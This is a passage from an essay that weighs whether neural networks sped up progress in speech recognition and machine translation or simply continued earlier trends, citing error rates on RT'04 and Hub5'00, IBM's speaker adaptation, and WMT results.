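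This is a good argument that the network was an important invention, but a weaker one that its gain was unlike earlier gains, because older techniques had also removed about a third of the errors when measured from a simple system. IBM's second pass in 2004, which adapted the models to the speaker, cut the error rate by 30%, from 26.7% to 18.8%. The benefits of the network and of speaker adaptation also overlapped, so the network's advantage shrank once Microsoft adapted both of its systems to the speaker.

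The opposite view is that the improvement credited to deep learning was already under way. A leading telephone speech recogniser included large neural networks in 2004. On the RT'04 calls, errors fell by 5.2% a year between 2004 and 2017, close to the 6% a year of 2000–2004. To explain why the change nevertheless felt sudden, *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) argues that many applications had appeared for which imperfect systems were "good enough to be capitalized on commercially", not that AI had suddenly met its old ambitions. Early researchers had judged translation programs against human translators, for example by translating a sentence from English into Russian and back, whereas most people in 2017 wanted only the gist of a web page. A small improvement can make a product useful if its quality was just below what people would accept.

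That explanation accounts for the excitement over products better than it accounts for the scores. Edinburgh's German systems improved on a fixed text, whose difficulty did not depend on users' expectations. The essay's claim that current systems would "fail miserably" on the early tests is also out of date, since judges in the 2025 WMT contest put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group more often than the human reference translations.

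The more serious problem for the continuity view is that the older methods were running out of ways to improve. Speech laboratories had no large new collections of phone calls to train on, and Edinburgh's best statistical system for German gained only 0.1 BLEU in 2016. Neural networks removed two thirds of the errors on Hub5'00 between 2011 and 2021 with almost no additional training speech. The best results could therefore have stayed on the earlier trend even if Gaussian mixtures and phrase tables would have improved more slowly than before. How much more slowly is unknown, because the leading laboratories moved their effort to neural networks.
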